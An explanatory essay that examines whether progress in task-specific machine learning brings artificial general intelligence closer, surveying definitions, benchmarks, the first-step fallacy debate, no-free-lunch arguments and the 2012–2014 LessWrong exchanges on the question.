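# Whether progress in practical machine learning brings artificial general intelligence closer

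## What the question means

Researchers disagree about whether machine learning built for particular tasks, such as translating text or playing Go, brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. Some think this work is too far removed from general intelligence to advance it, while others think that only experiments with working systems show which theoretical questions matter.

AGI is a system that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. More precise definitions differ. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the research field its name, required a degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a standard that is easier to test, which is the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult,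 measured with the kinds of test batteries that psychologists use on people. The 2007 definition puts more weight on learning new things and the 2025 definition on what a system can already do, so a system could be close to meeting one and far from meeting the other.

A narrow AI is a system built or tuned for one task or one family of tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the classic example. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but nobody could have applied its skill to another problem without substantial reprogramming, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012). IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, but the same paper says that people would have had to rewrite much of it and score new data by hand to move it into insurance or call-centre work.

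Practical machine learning is the research and engineering that aims to make learning systems work on present tasks, as opposed to the theory of intelligence in general. Much of what it produces is narrow AI, but a general method can produce a narrow system. One example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A panel of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, judged in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021) that the procedure for making the Go player was general but the player was not. Whether AlphaGo was a step towards AGI therefore depends partly on whether one means the procedure or the player.

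### How the label "AGI" arose

The founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s wanted machines that could think in general. The mainstream later moved to problems in single domains and to solutions that worked only there, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Wang (2007) dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he last updated in February 2026. According to a statement about the AGI conferences on Underline's page *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, this shift is why those still pursuing the original goal needed another name.

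The name came out of a search for a book title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) dates Legg's suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997.) The editors decided against "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built things like Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning, about whether machines have minds.

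Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He also said he learned at the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda in 2006, how many researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of harming their reputations.

*Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) describes the claim behind the label, which Goertzel calls the core AGI hypothesis: creating and studying a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differs in kind from creating and studying a system with much narrower scope. Goertzel and Pennachin still granted that solving subproblems in isolation contributes "to a certain extent", but thought most of their colleagues overestimated how much. They wanted research that engineered whole systems, so they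 also excluded purely theoretical work that never reaches the technical details of software.

### Four meanings of "carry-over"

Carry-over is the use of ideas, tools or findings from practical machine learning in building AGI. Two people can agree on the facts about a system and still disagree about whether its success "carries over", because the phrase can refer to at least four different claims.

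One way practical machine learning could bring AGI closer is that the people who build AGI will reuse an algorithm, network design or training procedure developed for a present task. Goertzel and Pennachin doubted this in particular, arguing that in many cases the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system.

Practical progress might also bring artificial general intelligence closer by revealing the right theoretical questions. For example, engineers who trained one network on several tasks in turn found that learning new tasks could erase what it had learned about the old ones, a problem that AI100 calls catastrophic interference. A theorist of learning can try to explain this even if nobody uses those networks or their code again.

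A more practical claim is that progress in machine learning brings AGI closer by supplying resources. Commercial success pays for chips and data centres, and it produces trained people and software tools. A later AGI project might use all of these even if it abandoned the methods that earned the money.

Lastly, a result may be evidence about when AGI will come. Unlike in the other three senses, the result need not help bring AGI about. A surprising success can give good reason to expect AGI sooner without bringing it nearer, and a method that later proves essential may seem unimportant when it appears.

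The transformer, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, weighs the parts of an input by their relevance to one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, it significantly improved translation and other tasks and eventually led to today's most advanced models. If those models are a step toward AGI, the answer on methods is yes. The answer on timing could still have been no, since someone who saw only the higher translation score in 2017 had little reason to change their estimate of when AGI would arrive, because the same score might have come from training on more translated sentences.

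Now suppose it did come from there, with some hand-tuning for French and German. An AGI project could reuse little of the method, but the product sells and the company buys more chips, so the progress does bring AGI closer in terms of resources.

Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*, in a 2024 copy, says that translating as well as the best human translators may require general intelligence, because the translator has to follow the author's argument, know the subject and reproduce the author's intent, all at once. If that is right, a system that translated this well would be strong evidence about when AGI will arrive, whether or not later systems kept its design. In an April 2024 notice on the same article, editors objected that large language models have arguably solved most such problems already. Many researchers deny that these models are AGI, so either the tasks were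 easier than people supposed or the models are more general than their critics think.

### Language models and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units whose connection strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and have it predict what comes next or what is missing. AI100 gives the example of a sentence that begins "I really enjoyed reading your", where "book" should get a higher probability than "coffee". The text supplies the right answer, so no one has to label anything, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developers then train the model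 further, partly on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, people or programs score them, and the training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores for conversation come from human preferences, while a program can often check answers in mathematics and computer code. According to the same report, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from this later training and from giving models more computing power at the time of use.

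Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures only how many of those tasks a system gets right under test conditions. Any broader conclusion is an inference, and it can be wrong for several reasons. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a score is only as general as the task set. The party that claims to have reached AGI may also have picked the tasks. The model may have seen the questions in training, which *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) compares to an examinee having the answer key. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that existing tests leave out parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in controlled tests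 than in real use.

### Is a language model narrow?

Sources disagree about whether current AI systems are narrow or general, and much of the later argument depends on the answer. In 2021 AI100 classed all state-of-the-art applications as narrow AI, but called transformers a promising tool for making more general systems. Official bodies classified systems differently in 2026. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel set up by the United Nations General Assembly, contrasts task-specific AI with general-purpose systems that can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes language models as general-purpose and self-driving cars as narrow.

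However, "general-purpose" is a much weaker term than "generally intelligent". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it even to models that predict the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt them to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. A system that isn't narrow by this standard can still be nowhere near AGI.

Part of the difficulty is that the question calls for a yes or no, while several proposed definitions of AGI use degrees. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed rating systems separately on performance and on breadth, which they classed as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split and proposed five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* divides cognition into ten broad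 abilities, scores each one, and takes the plain average, which came to 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the averaging because strength in one ability can hide the complete lack of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no capacity to store new memories would score 90%, even though that gap would soon be obvious in most jobs.

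No scale resolves the underlying disagreement about how to recognize general intelligence. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whatever process it uses. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* argues instead that the right question is how a system reached its answer, because a correct answer does not show that general intelligence produced it. Wang traces many of the current debates to the meaning of "general". Those who take it to mean solving every problem that humans can solve tend to see LLMs as the right path. In a 2007 text, Wang and Goertzel used the word for the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", so by their definition a system must be able to keep learning.

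The evidence best supports treating generality as a matter of degree. A model that translates, writes code and sits law exams is less narrow than Deep Blue, even if part of its training aimed at particular skills such as mathematics. But it still has large gaps in its abilities, so it does not have general intelligence. If LLMs are classed as narrow, critics can dismiss their success as one more narrow success and raise the old objection of the first-step fallacy, the error of treating an early success as proof that the same path leads to the final goal. If LLMs are even partly general, practical machine learning has already produced something broader than the specialised systems that AGI's founders complained about.

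### What depends on the answer

A forecaster needs to know what to infer from rising scores. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) show how such a forecast starts. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", or a factor of 10 billion over a decade if the trends hold. They acknowledge that predicting abilities from effective compute is harder. Even the efficiency figure is based on particular tasks, and one of its sources is the fall in the computation needed to match a 2012 result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. So even if the arithmetic is right, it may predict only better scores on the kinds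 of task used to produce it. To forecast a date for AGI, the forecaster must also assume either that present methods will reach it without a new paradigm or that money and computing power will produce one.

There is no agreed measure of the distance left to AGI. In his survey article *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) thought it fairly easy to say what would show that human-level AGI had arrived, such as a robot graduating from a university, but he found measures of partial progress much more controversial. High scores alone are not enough. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that machines have been superhuman at calculation and information retrieval for decades without this leading to claims of AGI.

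A researcher, by contrast, has to decide what to work on. Goertzel took his doctorate in mathematics because he thought the narrow AI then popular in computer science departments had little to do with his goals, and he and Pennachin later wrote that AGI is "properly the primary focus" of the field. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, gave similar advice in 2005, in a passage that Adams and colleagues quote. He recommended building a system with modest built-in abilities that can learn and be taught, rather than automating jobs with one special-purpose system after another. Someone who thinks that experiments reveal the right questions would instead get a present-day system to work and study where it fails.

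The forecaster and the researcher can reasonably give different answers. A person might believe that commercial machine learning brings AGI closer because it pays for the computers, and so shorten their forecast. The same person might still think their own career is better spent on something else, because the methods will not last and the money will arrive with or without one more engineer.

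## The view that success on narrow tasks is not a step towards general intelligence

People who think that narrow successes bring general intelligence no closer often accuse the other side of the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that an early success will lead to the final goal. In a 2012 history of the idea, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, credited the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. Dreyfus compared people who make this assumption to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. They may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. Dreyfus also went further, and saw no reason to think that the field was making progress towards truly intelligent machines, or even that such machines were possible.

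### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, described the mistake in his own field, machine translation. He recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half of his working time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about three million dollars that year. Early trials had produced rough English versions of Russian, German and French texts that an expert reader could use, and many researchers came to feel that they would soon have a working system. Bar-Hillel thought this was an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones and the few that remained were very hard.

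The easy part of a task can look like nearly all of the work. Bar-Hillel (1959), in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, imagined a Russian sentence of twenty words, each with two possible English renderings, which gives 2^20, or about a million, possible translations. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each. Only 3^4, or 81, possibilities remain, so the program seems to have done almost everything. But the last four words may need a kind of knowledge that the program does not have at all. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80 per cent fallacy" for this mistake, and expected the last 20 per cent to take many times the effort of the first 80.

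Bar-Hillel's example of the missing knowledge was a short story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A reader picks the enclosure at once, because people know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make a computer do the same. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine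 do so in the same situations.

### The argument in three steps

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the objection to later systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She listed four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, the first being the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people often announce a result on one task as a first step, as they did with Deep Blue and Watson, and that they called GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, a step toward general intelligence. She also repeated a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

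Put together, the case that Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Mitchell make runs as follows:

1. The system succeeded because of features of a closed task, such as fixed rules, a clear score or a large supply of similar examples.
2. General intelligence needs common sense, which no closed task supplies.
3. So the success does not measure how much of the distance to general intelligence the field has covered.

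Dreyfus explained in the 1960s that chess is a closed task because a finite set of concepts fixes every possible position, so a program can in principle search them all. Betting on horses is not closed, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. The horse's age, its jockey and its past results usually matter most, but the result may depend on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or whether the horse is allergic to a plant near the track. A program that tried to check every such fact would never finish, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes lose to a person who noticed one that mattered.

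A task can also be closed in a less obvious way, through what Mitchell described as "shortcut learning", in which a system picks up statistical patterns in its training data that lead to the right answers for the wrong reasons. By 2021 machines had beaten the measured human scores on several well-known tests of reading and language understanding, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than people. Many of those tests contained patterns that a system could exploit without having the skill the test was named for. For results like these, there is good evidence that success relied on features of the task.

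The claim about common sense is harder to test because the term covers so much. Mitchell included basic knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and other agents, much of which may be innate, and the abilities to form abstract concepts and reason by analogy from past experience. She wrote that no one yet knew how to give machines this knowledge or these abilities. She left open whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing, and ended by asking how anyone could assess progress towards general AI. The second step of the argument therefore rests on a record of failure up to 2021, which does not prove that later attempts had to fail.

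### Whose intelligence solved the problem?

Peter Voss gives an engineer's version of the argument in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, an essay on Towards Data Science. He argues that much of the intelligence in narrow AI belongs to the people who build the system. They select and label the data, choose the architecture and adjust the parameters until the program solves one well-defined problem. Voss includes machine learning, since people still make these choices even when the program learns from examples. The program cannot draw on its designers' intelligence when the problem changes.

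Voss also argues that narrow systems use too many different designs and data formats for engineers to combine them into one mind, and that abilities such as long-term memory or learning from a single example cannot be "bolted on" afterwards. He adds that commercial pressure favours specialists, because a specialist is usually the fastest and cheapest solution to a given problem. Voss is the chief executive of Aigo.ai, which builds a rival kind of system, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. That does not make the argument wrong, but his claim that almost all current work is incompatible with AGI needs more support than he gives it. His point about combining systems also assumes that the way to build a general system is to join many narrow ones. Developers of language models instead trained one network on text about a wide range of subjects.

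Even so, people still do a great deal of work around such a network. Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, uses this observation to define narrowness. A system is narrow in a given setting if a human must adjust it from outside whenever a change in the setting requires it to behave differently. The definition depends on who does the adapting, not on how many tasks the system can do. Kriuk grants that current models can write poetry, summarise law, explain thermodynamics and fix computer code, and he calls the effect of scale on this kind of breadth "triumphant". He still counts the models as mostly narrow, because people have to write the prompts, choose the settings for further training and decide which documents the model should look up.

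He also proposes a way to measure progress away from narrowness, which he calls the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number they would choose for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs fifty settings, and a more adaptive system needs five and performs 95% as well, the adaptive system's index is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The specialist scores zero, however good it is at its task.

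This improves on simply denying that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, because it offers a continuum that people can measure. But it supports Kriuk's verdict on language models less than he thinks. If someone can move a model to a new task with three choices where a specialist needs fifty, the first factor is already 0.94. Kriuk's fuller definition of an adaptive system also counts in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to examples in its prompt, as a system reconfiguring itself. Yet he treats writing the prompt as human tuning. By that standard, a new employee who needs a briefing before each assignment would be narrow too. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by fixing their choices during training, where the index would not count them.

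### Progress at one level of description

A second work from 2026 tries to show that narrow advances cannot, in principle, add up to general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a lawyer in New Delhi, lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and assigns them to different levels of description. Some concern computation, while others concern evolution and development, the norms of institutions such as law, or the incentives among agents with different goals. Bakshi argues that an advance at one level does not by itself amount to progress at the others. Better cause-and-effect reasoning, for example, would not enable a system to take part in a legal order.

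The argument extends philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of why economics and psychology do not reduce to physics. Money can take the form of coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer, so no physical description covers all money and nothing else. Economists therefore need their own laws, which nobody can translate into the laws of physics. Bakshi says the same of the constraints on intelligence, but acknowledges that the analogy stretches Fodor's argument, which was about the relations between sciences.

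The weakness in this argument is that changes at one level can cause changes at another even if neither level can be reduced to the other. Inflation does not appear in any law of physics, but a government can still cause it by running its printing presses day and night. Similarly, a change in how a network learns might produce abilities that we can describe only in psychological terms. Fodor's point that many physical arrangements can realise the same higher-level property even makes this a little easier to believe, because one of those arrangements could arise without anyone designing it to have that property.

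Whether gains spread is therefore an empirical question, and Bakshi treats it as one. Bakshi asserts that transfer has been poor so far and that advances in language models, for example, have not produced advances in robot control. The preprint also lists in advance results that would count against the thesis. One is a single model that improves proportionally on tasks that depend on a body and tasks that do not, with the same weights and no task-specific training. Another is a strong correlation, across families of leading models, between scores for connecting words to the world and scores for causal reasoning. Evidence on transfer between tasks, which a later section covers, bears on this argument more than anything in Fodor does.

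### What early success does and does not show

The first-step argument is sound as a warning against certainty, and Mitchell's history of failed predictions shows how often people have needed that warning. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Several car companies predicted that self-driving cars would arrive in 2020, and Mitchell reported in 2021 that none of these predictions had come true.

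A forecaster can express the warning in odds. Suppose she thinks present methods are as likely to lead to AGI as not, and gives a chess program a 0.9 probability of beating the world champion if they do and 0.8 if they do not. When the program wins, her odds move only from 1:1 to 9:8. She learns little from the win because she expected it nearly as much either way. Her odds would move much further after a result that a dead-end method would be unlikely to produce.

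However, it does not follow that early success contributes nothing. That conclusion requires another premise, that nothing people build or learn in solving a closed task will help build a general system. The analogy of the monkey in the tree makes this premise seem obvious, but we know that climbing contributes nothing to a moon landing because we know how rockets work. Nobody knows how to build a general intelligence, so nobody can say in advance which present work resembles climbing trees and which resembles early work on engines. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that a given result is a step forward.

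Critics noticed early on that Dreyfus based much of his argument on what people could not yet do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus concluded no algorithm would work because he could not imagine how one could. Papert was a leading AI researcher and his tone was hostile, but his complaint also applies fairly well to Bar-Hillel's remark about "no existing or imaginable program".

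Machine translation has since provided a test of that remark. In *Machine Translation*, Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024) describe how several generations of systems would handle an ambiguity like Bar-Hillel's: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system that applies hand-written rules to one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" as the bird. A statistical system can learn that French translators more often use the verb for lowering oneself when "football" appears nearby. These examples illustrate how the methods work and are not experimental results. The authors conclude that language models' strong performance in translation calls Dreyfus's criticism into question, at least if one judges by behaviour alone.

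Bar-Hillel was right that the early success of machine translation was a poor guide to where the solution would come from, since the dictionaries and rules of the 1950s did not grow into today's systems. He was also right that the surrounding paragraph is not enough, because the story about John never mentions the size of a playpen. But he was wrong to think that the missing knowledge would have to come from an encyclopedia that people had written for the machine, with a scheme for drawing inferences from it. Models now acquire much of this knowledge in pretraining, as a by-product of learning to predict text. Work on translation was still fruitful, because the transformer succeeded at translation before it became the basis of general-purpose models.

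Mitchell's own paper contains a hint of this more generous view. She quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who in 1977 compared AI to alchemy but added that the alchemists' practical experience gave others the data from which they could develop chemistry. An alchemist who made a new compound was no closer to turning lead into gold, but his work contributed to a science that neither he nor his critics could have described.

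### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Mitchell, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks where a system must learn from very little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, a user puts a few examples of a task into the prompt, and the model continues with new cases without any change to its weights.

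This reply is aimed at the premise that the success relied on features of a closed task. Deep Blue's designers built it around the rules of chess. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text, and users could then show it tasks that its developers had not specifically trained it to do. Text prediction has a fixed objective and an exact score, so in one sense it is as closed as chess. But the text can be about anything, including toy boxes and playpens, and a model that learns facts about these things will predict the text better. The original argument did not cover tasks that combine a fixed scoring rule with open content.

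The reply does not refute the premise about common sense. A model might learn new tasks from a few examples and still fail where any child would succeed, and the shortcuts that Mitchell described could explain some of its successes too. Ngo's example is also better evidence about adapting to tasks that resemble something in an enormous body of text than about adapting to tasks that resemble nothing in it. Still, few-shot learning should shift the forecaster's odds more than a chess victory does, because a method that could only exploit the peculiarities of one task would probably not have produced it.

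Ngo's second point counts against dismissing tasks as easy once machines have solved them. Mitchell had argued that chess and Go turned out to be easier for machines than walking through a crowd. Ngo replied that, if so, we should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are easy for them as well. This inference is far from certain, because chess and Go are finite games with fixed rules and physics research is not. But critics who keep reclassifying solved tasks as easy need a way to identify the easy tasks before a machine solves them.

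### Giving up generality as the goal

All of these writers treat general intelligence as the goal and disagree about whether narrow work leads to it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject that goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who also doubts that language models are the right path. They argue that even people are not general. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because the rest of us are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can now beat him. They say people feel general because they cannot perceive the tasks outside their range.

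In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns something new. They expect specialized systems to do the best work, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry. Their example is AlphaFold, whose accuracy in predicting protein structures came from training and design choices aimed at that one problem.

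Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, every algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem given the same weight. For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and guesses the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, the third digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first two are, so a program that guesses that patterns will continue does no better than one that guesses that they will break. To do better than chance, a program needs some assumption about which strings are more likely.

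Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy limits how general a system can be. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore outperform one that attempts everything, and no system could be good at every computable task.

The theorem is correct, but it averages over all possible problems, and these do not occur equally often in the world. Almost all of the strings in a complete list are patternless noise, whereas the problems that people care about come from a world with stable objects, regular causes and languages that millions of people share. A learner that assumes such regularities could do better than chance on a very wide range of real problems and do worse than chance only on problems that never arise. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that gains depend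 on assumptions about the class of problems a system will face. Given this, the theorem rules out an intelligence that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that can do the range of intellectual work that people do.

The argument about energy has a similar gap. It counts the energy for each task separately, as if nothing learned for one task could help with another. The authors acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How often each happens is an empirical question. They also accept that one system could match the specialists if it sent each problem to a specialised part of itself. The choice between one general system and many narrow ones is then partly a question of what counts as one system.

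Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claimed that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair answer to the claim about what brains can do in principle, but it has less force against definitions of AGI that require only the breadth of a human adult. Goldfeder and colleagues call such definitions inconsistent because human abilities are not truly general, but this is an objection to the word "general" and gives no reason to think that the ability cannot be achieved.

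Their own proposal requires much of the same ability as general intelligence. A system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do must contain a very broad learner, even if it produces only specialists. AlphaFold meets their standard for specialised performance, but people had to design it for proteins. A superhuman adaptable intelligence would have to do that design work itself, and we cannot tell from AlphaFold's accuracy how close anyone is to building one.

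## The 2012–2014 dispute over whether machine learning was too far from general intelligence to matter

Between 2012 and 2014, supporters of the two views argued with each other on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Many participants worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or argued with it. MIRI did mathematical research on how to make a future AGI safe, so its staff and critics had a practical reason to ask how far machine learning was from general intelligence. Safety researchers could learn from studying existing systems if those were early versions of AGI, but they might do better to work on theory if AGI would be quite different.

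### Could AGI grow out of a driverless car?

In 2012 one participant thought that a working AGI was more likely to come from expanding a driverless car than from an academic programme. Engineers would keep improving the car's "judgement" until it was useful for more than driving. Others who liked the idea pointed to evolution, which seemed to have built general intelligence by stacking narrow abilities. Engineers could add a module for each task the car's software could not handle, and a supervising module to choose which one to use.

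Opponents replied that driving requires only a limited model of the world. A car might learn to predict where its owner wants to go by tracking the owner's habits or phone, without working out the owner's motives. One opponent also asked what would happen when the machine met a task for which it had no module. Engineers could give it modules for driving, walking and playing the guitar, but they would have to write another for conversation, and having built the car would not make that easier. Another participant thought that narrow systems were unlikely to turn into AGI but contained parts that people could use to build it.

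The idea that work on smart cars would not lead to AGI came up again in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a January 2014 LessWrong discussion. One commenter suggested that buying AGI start-ups and putting their programmers to work on smart cars would be a good way to delay dangerous AGI. Another asked why Google wouldn't let the people at DeepMind, which it was buying, pursue AGI instead. The second commenter's guess was better, since DeepMind went on to build AlphaGo.

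The point about conversation has also held up. Machines learned to converse because developers trained networks to predict text, and nobody achieved this by extending a self-driving system. This is evidence against driving as a starting point, but much weaker evidence about whether an AGI will consist of many specialised parts, because engineers can add parts to a language model too.

### Sixty years and a "small dent"

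The fullest exchange began on 6 June 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, posted a draft paper about AI systems that rewrite themselves. The post drew 259 comments, according to LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents*. Yudkowsky and his co-author wanted to know how a system that builds a successor could trust it to keep the same goals. In a purely logical setting, the first system would have to prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true, so the first system cannot fully trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky acknowledged that all this was very far from how a realistic AI would work.

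Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, doubted that the paper would help anyone make AGI safe. He said Yudkowsky would have to show that his model was not just one of, say, 10^10 designs that were about equally likely to be built.

Yudkowsky answered that ideas apply to more than one design. Every new computer program is unique, but programmers do not start from nothing each time. If an idea applies to only one of 10^10 equally likely designs, the chance that it will be useful is one in 10^10. If it applies to a tenth of them, the chance is one in ten, however many designs there are. Yudkowsky also objected that Sinick's argument would imply that AI research had achieved nothing useful in sixty years.

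Sinick listed chess programs, automated translation, driverless cars and speech recognition among the field's advances, but thought they had made only "a small dent" in the problem of general intelligence. His evidence was second-hand. He had spoken to three machine learning graduate students at different elite universities and to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT, and few of the scientists he knew thought anyone had a promising research agenda for AGI.

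When Yudkowsky summarised this position as "no progress", Sinick corrected him, saying he meant that there had not been enough progress to produce a research programme with a reasonable chance of success. Sinick was highly confident that some recent advances in narrow AI would eventually contribute to AGI, though not necessarily in a way that anyone could foresee.

He also thought that experiments were the way to find out. The engineers who built the first bridges had trillions of combinations of materials and features to choose from, but if they found that one material was too weak for any design, they could rule out every combination that included it. Suppose a bridge involves twenty choices with four options each, which gives 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, designs. If experiments rule out one option for each choice, 3^20 remain, or about 3.5 billion. Those twenty findings eliminate more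 than 99% of the designs before anyone builds a bridge. Sinick thought that purely theoretical work lacked this kind of feedback, and named general relativity as one of the few successful theories that people had created without much experiment.

The two men's positions on machine learning therefore partly overlapped. Sinick thought the field had made little visible progress towards AGI, but expected experiments to show how to reach it. Yudkowsky defended a piece of pure theory by arguing that mainstream AI research had been making good progress all along. Both arguments depended on ideas from one system being useful in another.

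### How many papers have to matter?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, joined in because he suspected he was one of Sinick's three informants. He thought "zero progress" was too strong, but said that most machine learning research was neither relevant to AGI nor meant to be, and he did not think Sinick or Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky agreed that the typical paper was not progress towards AGI, but said it was enough if a tiny fraction of papers were.

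Both statements can be true. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 machine learning papers a year and one in 1,000 contains something AGI needs. A paper chosen at random is almost certainly irrelevant, but the field still produces about ten relevant papers a year. The chance of a year with none is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

Whether a tiny fraction of relevant papers "suffices" also depends on how tiny it is. Suppose AGI needs ten separate ideas, and each relevant paper supplies one of them at random. The first few papers nearly always add something new, but when only one idea is missing, nine relevant papers out of ten repeat what people already know. On average it takes 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29, relevant papers to collect all ten ideas. If researchers publish 10,000 papers a year, this takes about three years when one paper in 1,000 is relevant, 29 years when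 one in 10,000 is, and almost three centuries when one in 100,000 is. If one of the ten ideas concerns something that machine learning researchers never work on, they will not find it however much they publish.

Sinick asked Yudkowsky to name some papers that he thought were progress towards AGI, and said that the question was not rhetorical. The question was fair, because it is hard to estimate what fraction of papers are relevant without any examples. But if a paper's relevance becomes clear only later, someone could be right about the fraction and still be unable to name a single relevant paper. Steinhardt's sentence also contained two claims that need not both be true, because a paper can be relevant to AGI without being intended to be, as the transformer paper arguably was.

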